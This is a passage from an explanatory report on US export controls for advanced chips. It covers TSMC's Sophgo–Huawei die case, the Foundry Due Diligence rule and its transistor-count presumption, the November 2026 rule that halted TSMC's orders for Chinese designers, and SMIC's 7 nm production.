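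TSMC has cited this limited view in its public defense. Bloomberg's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes TSMC's annual report for 2024, which describes the limit as inherent in a foundry's role in the supply chain. TSMC published that warning six months after the Sophgo discovery, while already under investigation. The limits are real, but they depend partly on how much a foundry chooses to ask.

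### Whether TSMC should have known

Critics of TSMC may be arguing that it should have recognized Huawei as the customer, which matters under footnote 1 because that rule applies only if the supplier knows Huawei is involved. They may also be arguing that TSMC should have realized the die was too powerful to send to China without a license, whoever had ordered it.

The best argument that TSMC should have recognized Huawei is that TSMC had made the original Ascend 910. Sophgo's chip closely resembled that processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, and TSMC presumably still had the old layout. But the resemblance may have been hard to spot. The newer die was almost 50% larger than the 2019 computing die, whose area Huawei gave as 456 square millimeters. Design software can also arrange the gates and wires differently each time, even from the same circuit descriptions.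 Foundries promise to keep each customer's designs confidential, and in 2023 they had no general duty to compare new layouts with those of former customers.

TSMC might have found the match sooner by taking apart a 910B itself, but it had little apparent reason to while the industry believed SMIC made the chip.

The volume is harder to explain. Three million dies is about 20 times the number of AI chips that Goldman Sachs expected Cambricon, a much better-known designer, to make in 2025. US rules had also left Chinese AI companies short of powerful processors, so a buyer for that many large dies should have been easy to name. TSMC could reasonably have asked Sophgo who was buying the dies and which servers used them. Bitmain's large chip purchases may have made orders from its affiliate Sophgo seem less strange, but mining chips are small and have little in common with a 665-square-millimeter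 AI processor.

However, the $500 million was only 0.3% of TSMC's combined revenue of about $159 billion in 2023 and 2024. This makes a deliberate violation unlikely, because TSMC would have risked its access to American equipment for very little money. The account's small size may also help explain why nobody at the company looked more closely.

TSMC had been much more careful with Biren in 2022, partly because of public information about the speed of Biren's chips. Sophgo did not advertise the die in Huawei's processor as a rival to Nvidia. TSMC's screening seems to have worked better against a company that boasted about its chips than against one that didn't, although TSMC had the full layout in both cases.

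On the public record, TSMC should have questioned the chip's performance and the number of dies, at least once the density limits took effect. There is much less public evidence that it should have identified Huawei, and none that it did. US export rules count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so BIS could rely on internal emails or warnings that have not been made public.

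BIS may not need to prove that TSMC knew about Huawei. If a die was above the performance limits and TSMC knew it was going to China, TSMC needed a license even if it believed Sophgo was the only customer. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report that it could be in violation if a customer's product is found to be subject to controls and TSMC lacked the required authorization. The date of each delivery would matter, because until November 2023 the control applied only to chips that also reached the limit on link speed.

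Large AI dies are among the easier orders for a foundry to question, because their size and layout indicate what they are for. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei has also used shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a 5 nm data-center CPU. It has not published proof, and BIS does not appear to have confirmed the claim. If the claim is right, the AI performance limits would have helped little, because such chips can be legal to make for an ordinary Chinese customer, so TSMC would have needed to find out that the customer was Huawei.

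## The January 2025 rule that makes foundries check their customers

On January 16, 2025, three months after the discovery of TSMC-made dies in Huawei's processors, BIS published what is usually called the Foundry Due Diligence rule. It requires foundries to treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled AI processor until they have specific evidence to the contrary. Previously, a foundry could classify a chip using its customer's figures, and it needed a license only if the chip was above the performance limits. Foundries had to comply from January 31, with no grace period except for goods already in transit that day.

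### Why customers' figures were not enough

BIS had tried a milder approach in October 2023. It told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would combine high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate, and consult BIS if doubts remained.

BIS (2025) gave several reasons for replacing this test. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. Huawei's TSMC-made die, with an estimated 48 billion, was just under the threshold. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and hire a packaging company to build it into something more powerful.

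Foundries could not always check what customers told them, because a contract might forbid them from analyzing a confidential design file. BIS therefore chose two properties that are easier to verify, the process node and the number of transistors. A foundry always knows which node it is using, and it can work with the packaging company to determine the transistor count.

These measures are cruder than TPP, because a transistor count does not show what the transistors do. But they settle the kind of doubt that TSMC had about Biren in 2022. A foundry that cannot produce the required evidence needs a license, whatever its engineers or lawyers think of the chip.

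### The chips covered and the presumption

The rule applies to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The definition covers nearly every modern phone, laptop and server processor, but leaves out memory chips and the older chips in most household appliances.

A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship such a chip must presume two things about it:

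- The chip belongs to class 3A090.a, the most powerful class of AI chips.
- Its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

Without the second assumption, a customer could avoid the controls on a chip with a TPP below 4,800 by calling it a gaming processor.

In a separate rule that same week, BIS had introduced a worldwide license requirement for class 3A090.a. A foundry that could not overcome the presumption therefore needed a license to send the chip anywhere, even to a packaging company in the same country. The presumption does not apply to complete computers or to anyone further down the supply chain, so a shop that exports phones does not have to prove that the processors inside them are harmless.

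### Three ways to overcome it

**A statement from a trusted designer.** The foundry may rely on a datasheet, or another statement of TPP and performance density, if it comes from an approved or authorized designer and puts the chip outside 3A090.a. Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and put on a list. Authorized designers are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, most of which belong to international export-control agreements. Neither they nor their ultimate parent company may be located in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). They must also agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

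A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can make its own statement that the finished package is below a transistor limit. BIS reasoned that such a foundry knows what is in the package and does not need to rely on the customer's statement.

**Packaging by an approved company.** An approved packaging company can make the same statement, subject to the same limits.

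The count is the total for all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer cannot get below the limit by splitting a processor into several dies. Transistors in HBM do not count, but including HBM keeps the limit at its lowest level. The package's count must be below the applicable figure in the table.

| Year of delivery | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
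| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rule gives a higher limit for deliveries "completed in 2027" and another for 2029 or later, but none for 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake. The license table printed in January also mistakenly applied the worldwide requirement to everything in 3A090 except 3A090.a, the class it was meant for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the table in February but did not add a limit for 2028.

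A foundry can estimate the number of transistors in two ways. The quick method multiplies the area of the die by the greatest number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter:

estimated transistors = maximum density of the node × die area

This estimate is usually too high, because no real chip is packed that tightly throughout, so a chip that passes is safely below the limit. For closer cases, the foundry can use standard verification software to count the transistors in the layout file.

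Unlike the two packaging routes, the designer's statement has no transistor limit. An authorized designer in Germany could declare a low TPP for a chip with 80 billion transistors and HBM, and the declaration would formally overcome the presumption. BIS relied on the designer's record and home country. It considered companies in such countries less likely to lie to a foundry, partly because their governments also want to prevent diversion. The foundry must still investigate warning signs, including a low TPP for a chip this large.

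### The vetting form and quarterly reports

Foundries have extra duties toward authorized designers because the US government has not vetted these companies itself. The foundry must complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions for each designer, and any "yes" it cannot explain is a warning sign it must resolve before going ahead.

Some of the questions are about whether the company is real, such as whether it lacks a website, uses an email address on a different domain, or describes itself in a way that public records contradict. Others are about links to restricted companies, such as a shared address or senior engineers who also work for one. The form also covers the order, including whether the quantity is out of proportion to the customer's size, whether the customer is paying too much, and whether money is arriving from an unrelated company in a third country.

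Every three months the foundry sends BIS the completed forms, with the name of each authorized designer, its products and the number of chips sold. The reports include chips that are only presumed to be in 3A090.a. The first report was due on May 31, 2025. BIS put the duty on foundries because very few companies can make such chips and many more design them.

BIS expected the new requirements to produce 1,704 additional submissions and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes per submission. That might be enough time to copy sales figures into a report, but it seems very little for finding out who owns a start-up and whether its chief engineer also works for Huawei.

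### A large AI processor with HBM

Nvidia's Blackwell is an example of a chip that exceeds the limits. TSMC makes it on a 4 nm process, so the presumption applies. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its datasheet cannot overcome the presumption because Blackwell's TPP is many times 4,800. TSMC packages the chip outside China, but the chip has 208 billion transistors, about seven times the limit, and its HBM disqualifies it from the higher limits for later years. Blackwell therefore fails all three routes for overcoming the presumption and remains in 3A090.a.

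TSMC did not have to request a license for every shipment, because in January 2025 BIS also created a license exception for manufacturing. It covered shipments to private companies that were developing, producing or storing controlled computing products, provided that they were outside Macau and the D:5 countries and had no headquarters or ultimate parent in any of them. For 3A090.a chips, the Foundry Due Diligence rule limited the exception to those from approved or authorized designers. Nvidia's approval as a designer could not change its chip's classification, but it allowed TSMC to keep supplying the companies that build Nvidia's servers.

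Suppose an unknown start-up in Singapore orders an equally large chip. Singapore is in neither of the two country groups, so the start-up cannot become an authorized designer. TSMC cannot rely on the start-up's datasheet or use the manufacturing exception, and the chip is far too large for the packaging routes. TSMC would need a license before it could send a finished wafer even to a nearby packaging company. It would probably want the license before starting production, since it could not easily sell the wafers to anyone else.

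An order like Sophgo's would now fail for similar reasons, whatever performance figures the company gave TSMC. Sophgo's headquarters in China would rule out the designer route, and a package containing even one of the dies would be over the limit.

### Xiaomi's XRING O1

Xiaomi, a phone and car maker in Beijing, introduced the XRING O1 in May 2025 as the processor for one of its most expensive phones. Its own engineers designed the chip, and TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process. Xiaomi said the chip has 19 billion transistors on a die of 109 square millimeters.

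The 3 nm XRING O1 falls well within the definition of an advanced logic chip, so TSMC must initially presume that this phone processor is a data-center AI chip. Xiaomi cannot correct that mistake itself, because a company headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorized. TSMC therefore may not rely on Xiaomi's datasheet, even if it is accurate.

The packaging routes do work. The chip has no HBM, and 19 billion transistors are well below the limit of 30 billion. TSMC can package it in Taiwan and make the statement itself, or send it to an approved packaging company such as ASE. If TSMC uses the quick estimate, the result depends on its figure for the density of the 3 nm process:

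30 billion ÷ 109 mm² ≈ 275 million transistors per mm²

The chip passes immediately if the maximum density is below that. If it is higher, TSMC has to count the transistors in the layout, where the average is much lower:

19 billion ÷ 109 mm² ≈ 174 million transistors per mm²

Once TSMC has a valid statement, only the ordinary rules apply. The XRING O1 is not a data-center chip, its TPP is far below 4,800, and Xiaomi is not on the Entity List, so TSMC can ship the finished processors to China without a license. If Xiaomi instead had the Chinese company JCET package the chip, TSMC would need a license to send JCET the wafers, even though the finished chip would be the same.

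Suppose a carmaker in Shanghai designs a driving processor with 38 billion transistors and no HBM. In 2026 the chip would not qualify under either packaging route, and the rule has no procedure for showing that it will be used in cars, so the foundry would need a license to ship it. In 2029 the foundry could ship the same chip without a license.

### The industry's objections

BIS asked for comments after the rule had taken effect. In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of US chip industry revenue, accepted the rule's purpose but asked for several exemptions.

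The association wanted BIS to leave out chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. BIS had already explained its worry that a packaging company could combine small dies into a larger processor. To address this, the association suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or a similar capability, such as a connection to another die. With that condition, the proposal would have spared foundries a good deal of paperwork at little risk, though a phone processor like Xiaomi's would still have had too many transistors to qualify.

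The association was also concerned about prototypes. Foundries often put test designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and each customer may receive only a few hundred dies. The association asked BIS to exempt these shared wafers, or at least to allow up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. Even 600 large dies would make only a very small AI cluster. But designers also use prototypes to learn whether their chips work, which could be valuable to a company that plans to manufacture elsewhere. The association did not address this use. It also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process.

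The association's most practical complaint was that a foundry needs the packaging company's statement about the finished chip before it ships the wafer, but the packaging company cannot examine a finished chip until it has received and packaged the wafer. A statement made in advance can only describe the planned design. The association therefore asked BIS to stop requiring the statement for shipments to approved packaging companies. That would have solved the problem, but BIS would have lost its check on wafers leaving the foundry.

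The association also pointed out that layouts contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the wafer's surface even during production. It wanted BIS to exclude them from the count. The rule's counting instructions mention both active and passive transistors, so a cautious foundry might include the dummies and count a legal chip as over the limit.

Finally, it was unclear whether an approved company's subsidiaries were approved too. The association argued that they should be, including packaging plants in China owned by approved companies based elsewhere. Otherwise, it said, foreign competitors would take the business. BIS had excluded companies with headquarters in China because they might face pressure to give foundries false information. An American parent may be better able to resist such pressure, but the employees who count the transistors would still be working in China.

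When BIS amended this part of the rule in April 2026, it changed only a deadline and granted none of these requests.

### Approved companies and the moved deadline

The January 2025 rule listed 33 approved chip designers, about three-quarters of them American. The list included Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and the large cloud companies, as well as less obvious chip designers such as Boeing and the payments company Block. It also included Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, along with Sony, Infineon and Nokia. A second list had 24 packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

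The agencies on the committee that decides Entity List additions chose these companies based on their export record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips. New applicants must describe their owners and any ties to governments or armed forces, and agree to inspections by US officials. Rejection does not create a new license requirement, and BIS said it had made this explicit so that companies would not be afraid to apply.

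Other designers in Taiwan and the two country groups could at first be authorized without applying to BIS. Starting April 13, 2026, designers were to have this status only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. On April 7, BIS postponed the change to December 31. According to BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), companies needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

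Because of the 180-day limit, these companies can lose their status if BIS is slow to decide. A designer that applied on December 31, 2026, would lose its status on June 29, 2027, if BIS had not decided by then. The foundry could then no longer rely on the designer's datasheets, even if the designer had done nothing wrong. Smaller chips could still qualify through packaging, but a designer of large processors would need a license for each one.

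### Chinese-owned companies abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule, the separate rule that had introduced the worldwide license requirement, raised a more serious question. It was the Biden administration's plan to control exports of AI chips to almost every country. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. More than a year later, BIS had not published a formal rescission or a replacement.

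Exporters began asking whether they could now sell AI chips freely to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that they could not. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the license requirement for these subsidiaries had been in force since November 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule. The requirement applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself was. Genuine data-center operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

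China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls. In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Liu (2026) reported that trade lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction. It still mattered because Chinese technology companies had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia for computing power they could not get at home.

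The guidance did not mention foundries. Within two days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that BIS had not mentioned any duty on chip producers to ensure their orders did not go to Chinese subsidiaries abroad (FDD, 2026). On June 8, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for such subsidiaries, according to *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026).

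On June 17, BIS issued a further answer, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), but it dealt only with whether the guidance also covered computers and other products containing the chips. According to Senator Warren's July 17 letter for the Senate Banking Committee, the document's file name originally began with "fdd", the usual initials of the Foundry Due Diligence rule, and BIS later changed it. The letter also cites a June 23 Politico Pro report headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". BIS may therefore have drafted guidance for foundries and dropped it, though a file name and a headline are weak evidence.

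### Whether the duty still applied

Warren argued that BIS had accidentally disabled the foundry rule. The rule required foundries to presume that a chip was in 3A090.a, but the worldwide license requirement for such chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was in 3A090.a and still ship it without a license to an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia.

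The two readings differ for only some customers. The table applies to large AI dies from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized.

| Foundry's customer | Worldwide requirement still applies | Worldwide requirement suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Designer in China | License | License |
| Designer in Malaysia with a known Chinese parent | License | License |
| Designer in Malaysia with no known Chinese parent | License | No license |

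A secret front company for a Chinese designer would be in the last row. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified in July that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. That is true on either reading, but the prohibition does little to prevent the sale if the foundry believes the front company is genuine. With the worldwide requirement in force, the foundry needs a license even when it suspects nothing.

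On August 6, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the rule remained in effect. He supported the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but worried that foundries could conclude that their own duties would not be enforced either. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31 or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. The second option would be more durable, because the duty would no longer depend on a rule that the government had decided not to enforce.

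BIS's documents support both readings. Its February 2025 correction set a separate compliance date, January 31, 2025, for the worldwide requirement on chips under the presumption. Foundries had therefore been under this duty for more than three months when BIS suspended what it called the AI Diffusion Rule's new compliance requirements. But in May 2026 BIS described the suspension more broadly, writing that its policy of non-enforcement covered the worldwide requirement except for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. It made no exception for foundries. A foundry's lawyer could reasonably have relied on that statement, although BIS wrote it in answer to a question about Chinese subsidiaries.

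There is no public evidence that a foundry took advantage of the doubt. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that TSMC had cut ties with other companies over concerns like those about Sophgo. TSMC had good reason to be careful because the worldwide requirement was still in the regulations, a policy of non-enforcement could change, and TSMC was already under investigation over the Sophgo order.

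Warren asked for the foundries' quarterly reports and any advice BIS had given them, and Moolenaar requested a briefing by August 31. BIS still treated the presumption as in force in November 2026, when it narrowed the ways to overcome it, according to Morrison Foerster.

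## The November 2026 rule and TSMC's halt to Chinese orders

On November 19, 2026, a new US rule made it much harder for foundries to make advanced chips for Chinese designers, including chips with no use in a data center. Until then, TSMC could ship a Chinese phone processor without a license if the package held fewer than 30 billion transistors and TSMC or an approved packaging company had confirmed the count. TSMC now needs a license for every logic chip it makes for a Chinese designer at 16/14 nm or below. By the next day, news organizations had reported that TSMC was halting such orders and that Samsung had paused some shipments to China.

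### The end of the transistor count for Chinese designers

The new interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still lets foundries rely on statements from approved or authorized designers but restricts the use of transistor counts. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a Korean electronics trade paper, a foundry can no longer use a transistor count if the designer is located in one of these places or has its ultimate parent company there:

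- China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5)
- a country in groups D:1 or D:4, which BIS lists because of national security and missile technology concerns
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil

A design house can be affected because of its own location or its parent's. The rule therefore affects a Singapore design house with a Dutch parent and an Amsterdam design house with a Singaporean parent. Both can still ask BIS to approve them as designers. A company headquartered in China cannot be approved or authorized, so it has no way left to overcome the presumption.

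The table shows the result when a customer not on the Entity List orders chips below the performance limits and TSMC or an approved company packages them outside China.

| Chip that TSMC makes | License before November 19 | License from November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own 3 nm phone processor, 19 billion transistors | No | Yes |
| Simple 16 nm television chip from a Chinese designer | No | Yes |
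| Simple 16 nm chip from an unapproved designer in Malaysia, delivered there | No | Yes |
| Simple 28 nm chip from a Chinese designer | No | No |
| MediaTek's 3 nm phone processor, sold to Xiaomi | No | No |

The higher transistor limits that BIS had planned for 2027 and 2029 no longer help Chinese designers. The exemption that the Semiconductor Industry Association requested in March 2025, for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, would now help them a great deal.

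### The government's reasons

BIS wrote that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere. By this account, the aim is to make these companies apply for permission, so that officials can see their orders and refuse them if necessary. 이 described a more specific concern, that Chinese investors could set up front companies in Southeast Asia and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make AI chips in pieces that are each below the transistor limit. The old rule already prevented this within a single package, but a customer could still order many smaller packages and connect them.

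The press release from BIS (2026) dealt only with remote access to computing power and did not mention the foundry change. According to the release, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed the work and written the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS had spent almost two years answering questions about the presumption, so it probably knew better than the National Security Council or the Treasury which ordinary chips depended on the transistor count.

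Besides the foundry change, the rule requires licenses for data centers that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power and for sending advanced AI chips to the five added countries. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule also settles much of the dispute over whether foundries still needed a license to ship presumed AI chips to countries outside the older controls. The worldwide license requirement is gone. According to Morrison Foerster, the government restored the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five others. A license requirement for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau still applies wherever those companies are located.

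Senator Warren had worried about unvetted designers in Singapore and Malaysia, and both countries are now on the list. A Chinese front company in either country needs a license even if the foundry believes the company is genuine. In Japan or Germany, it would apparently need one only if the foundry discovered its owner. Representative Moolenaar had suggested a separate worldwide requirement for foundries, which would have covered front companies there too.

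### TSMC's instructions

TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both had reviewed TSMC guidance that generally limited Chinese designers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging.

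A designer of modern processors can do very little with a 28 nm process. One of the largest chips Nvidia ever sold on that node, a graphics processor from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimeters, or about 13.3 million per square millimeter. At that density, a chip with as many transistors as Xiaomi's phone processor would be enormous:

19 billion ÷ 13.3 million per mm² ≈ 1,430 mm²

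Xiaomi's actual chip measures 109 square millimeters. Standard chip-printing machines can expose at most 858 square millimeters at once, so the 28 nm version could not be made as a single ordinary die. TSMC's offer of older nodes is therefore close to a refusal for Chinese designers of phone or AI processors, though makers of simple controllers and wireless chips can use it.

TSMC had three days to prepare, because BIS made the rule public on November 16 and it took effect on November 19. Data centers already serving Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a license. For shipments, Morrison Foerster describes only a conditional 30-day clause for goods already in transit. In 2020, TSMC had been given four months to finish Huawei's wafers. This time, it probably had many unfinished wafers for Chinese customers that it could no longer deliver.

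TSMC's decision to stop is easier to explain than its 2022 decision about Biren, when it was unclear whether the limits covered the chip. This time, the process node and the location of the customer's headquarters determine whether the rule applies, and TSMC knows both. TSMC was also still under investigation over the Sophgo order. It should be able to replace the lost business fairly easily at 5/4 nm and 3 nm, where TrendForce had found the lines full, but this may be harder at 16 nm.

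Some of the reported guidance goes further than the presumption. A conventional 28 nm chip falls outside the definition of an advanced logic chip, with or without HBM. TSMC may want to prevent customers from combining many older dies into one AI processor, or it may prefer a margin of safety.

TSMC is also looking more closely at who its customers are. According to the two people, its guidance calls for checks on a customer's operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. The rule itself calls for some of these checks. BIS wrote that foundries must investigate whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

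*TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put shipments to several designers, non-Chinese as well as Chinese, on hold while it reviewed whether they complied. A designer with a Chinese minority shareholder, or one in Singapore that had never applied for approval, could reasonably expect questions.

TSMC has not confirmed any of these details. It told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and would not comment on market rumors. The halt is fairly well supported, because Reuters, the Financial Times and Nikkei Asia each reported suspended work and the rule gives TSMC an obvious reason to suspend it. The limits to 28 nm and 40 nm and the list of checks depend on Reuters' two unnamed sources.

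### Samsung's customers

The Financial Times reported on November 19 that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers that some shipments would stop until the US government issued licenses. A summary on a Korean news site, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), names two of Samsung's customers, ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu. Samsung had not stopped all chip shipments to either company, and the size of the pause was unconfirmed.

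Samsung and Baidu announced in 2019 that Samsung would make Baidu's first Kunlun chip on its 14 nm process. Because 14 nm is the oldest generation the presumption covers, even a continued order for that chip would now need a license.

Some Chinese companies had relied on independent packaging and testing companies to confirm that their chips were outside the controls, according to 박. The January 2025 rule had created this procedure. The new rule withdrew it from all Chinese designers, including those whose packaging companies had counted the transistors correctly.

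Samsung may find it harder than TSMC to replace its lost orders. Its foundry business is far smaller, and Chinese companies that design their own AI chips are among the customers it can hope to win as a distant second to TSMC. But neither company has published the value of the paused orders.

### Phones and cars

The rule covers phone processors because foundries make them on the newest nodes. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

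Xiaomi has the most to lose because it designed its own main processor for some of its expensive phones. Oppo and Vivo mostly buy their main processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Both are approved designers, so TSMC can still rely on their datasheets and make their phone chips for sale in China.

A Chinese phone maker can still buy an advanced processor made by TSMC as long as another company designed it. Huawei was in the same position between May and August 2020, before BIS extended its rule to chips designed by other companies. The US government has less reason to close the gap this time, because Xiaomi is not on the Entity List and a phone processor is of little use for training large AI models. But the November 2026 rule threatens Xiaomi's years of work on its own chips and benefits two of the suppliers those chips were meant to replace.

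Press reports describe the change as the end of an exemption for chips with uses other than AI. The January 2025 rule as written had no such exemption, but most phone processors had few enough transistors to fall under its limit.

An industry source told the Financial Times that the US would probably license consumer phone chips but that the wait could seriously disrupt production. Phone makers sell most units of a new model in the months after launch, so a license that arrives a few months late can be nearly as damaging as a refusal. Chinese phone makers were already short of components and paying much more for memory, according to Sputnik.

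Car chips are also affected, according to Faisal. Some Chinese carmakers design their own processors for driver assistance, and these need advanced nodes to run AI software without using too much power. A carmaker could instead buy a processor from an approved designer such as Qualcomm, but it would have to adapt and retest its driving software, which is much more work than changing the processor in next year's phone.

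Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, adds televisions to the list of affected products and notes that the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes are about a decade old. Chips made on those nodes are now common in inexpensive electronics. A Chinese company designing a television chip probably has no export lawyers and has never needed a US license.

### Chinese AI chips at TSMC until November 19

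A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. Reuters did not name the designers and could not verify how TSMC had made their chips or under what arrangements. Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads are unlikely to be among them, because they are footnote 4 companies and TSMC needs a license for anything it makes for such companies.

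An unlisted designer could have done this legally with a chip that passed the transistor count and was below the October 2023 performance limits. A data-center chip with a TPP below 1,600, less than a tenth of the BR100's, needed neither a license nor a notification to BIS.

But the transistor count was a poor guide to performance. Biren's BR100 had 77 billion transistors and a TPP of 16,384. A chip with the same ratio and just under 30 billion transistors would be well above the performance limits:

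16,384 × 30 ÷ 77 ≈ 6,400 TPP

TSMC would still have needed a license for that chip, because passing the count did not change the chip's real performance. But to recognize this, TSMC had to estimate the TPP from the design or trust its customer's figures. According to The Straits Times, TSMC checked the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese designs. Even so, a careful customer could have ordered a smaller die than Sophgo's and understated its performance.

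There is no public evidence that anyone did so. The report of 7 nm access mainly shows that the earlier controls had never cut off Chinese AI designers as a group. BIS had cut off only listed companies and powerful chips. An unlisted designer with a modest chip could use a better foundry than any available in China, and what its engineers learned there would also be useful for more powerful chips. The new rule ends that access unless BIS grants licenses.

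### Reactions

The rule's text strongly supports the complaint that it is too broad. The government's stated concern is advanced AI, but a television chip now needs the same permission as an AI processor, even if its designer can prove that it is harmless. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the revisions were unexpected and would have major implications for a broad set of industries. The best defense of the broad wording is that a foundry no longer has to judge a Chinese customer's figures, which TSMC failed to do adequately with Sophgo. BIS could keep that benefit and spare most ordinary chips by restoring the transistor count with a much lower limit, such as the 10 billion the industry had proposed.

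The change also arguably came late. It took effect 25 months after TSMC-made dies were discovered in Huawei's processors. Any designer that wanted to stockpile chips had more than five months to order them even after the public warnings in early June 2026 about foundry orders from Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

이 reported concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging companies. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the US approved list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco. Smaller designers without approved status had been using these companies to get their chips shipped without a license. The Korean companies are still approved, but their approval is worth less because foundries can no longer rely on the companies' transistor counts for designers in China, Singapore or the other listed countries.

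Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help the US check how AI chips are used and would not let anyone evade export controls. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to send BIS their comments, but the rule applies in the meantime.

China warned the United States that it would retaliate over the new AI chip restrictions, The Straits Times reported. TSMC is an obvious target for pressure because it has a factory in Nanjing that makes 16 nm and 28 nm chips. The US controls cover deliveries within China, so TSMC needs an American license to send a 16 nm chip from Nanjing to a Chinese designer in Shanghai. If TSMC complies with the controls, the designer could in principle sue it under China's 2021 blocking statute.

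## SMIC as a replacement for foreign foundries

A Chinese designer that loses TMSC or Samsung can turn to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a partly state-owned foundry in Shanghai. If SMIC could match those foundries in quality and volume, losing them would do the designer little harm. By late 2026 SMIC was making phone processors about as fast as three-year-old rivals, along with most of China's new AI processors. But its yields were far lower than TSMC's, and China was short of advanced factory equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

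### Making 7 nm chips with older machines

To print their finest patterns, TSMC, Samsung and Intel use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Export bans have always kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a wavelength of 193 nm, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains. The best DUV machines can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure:

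2 × 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 80 nm

The 0.28 is a practical limit of the printing process, and 1.35 measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus.

SMIC's chips have much finer features than that. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) measured the features in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025, and inferred from their spacing how SMIC made them.

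| Part of the chip | Spacing | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
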